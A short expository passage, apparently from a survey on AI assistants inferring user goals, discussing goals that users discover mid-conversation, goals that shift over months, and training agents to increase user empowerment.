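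Inferring the user's goal is harder when the user hasn't formed it yet. In *DiscoverLLM* (2026), a user might start out wanting a poem that includes an animal and end up wanting a haiku about a tabby cat. Users can't request a detail until they discover that they want it, either because the assistant asks about it or because they see an example. A question such as "which animal?" may get no useful answer, while a draft could help the user decide.

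The user model must then include how each reply affects what the user wants. The developer also has to choose which goal counts, because inference can't settle that. If only the final goal counts, an assistant can succeed by talking a caller out of Indian food, but helping someone discover a better idea would be scored as a failure if only the original goal counts.

Inferring a user's goal becomes harder over longer periods. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out that people's broader goals can change over months, which undermines training methods that assume fixed preferences. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) instead trains agents to increase the user's empowerment, roughly their ability to influence what happens next, by helping them reach the points where important decisions arise. This requires neither inferring a goal nor listing possible goals, but empowerment is only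 a substitute for what the user wants.
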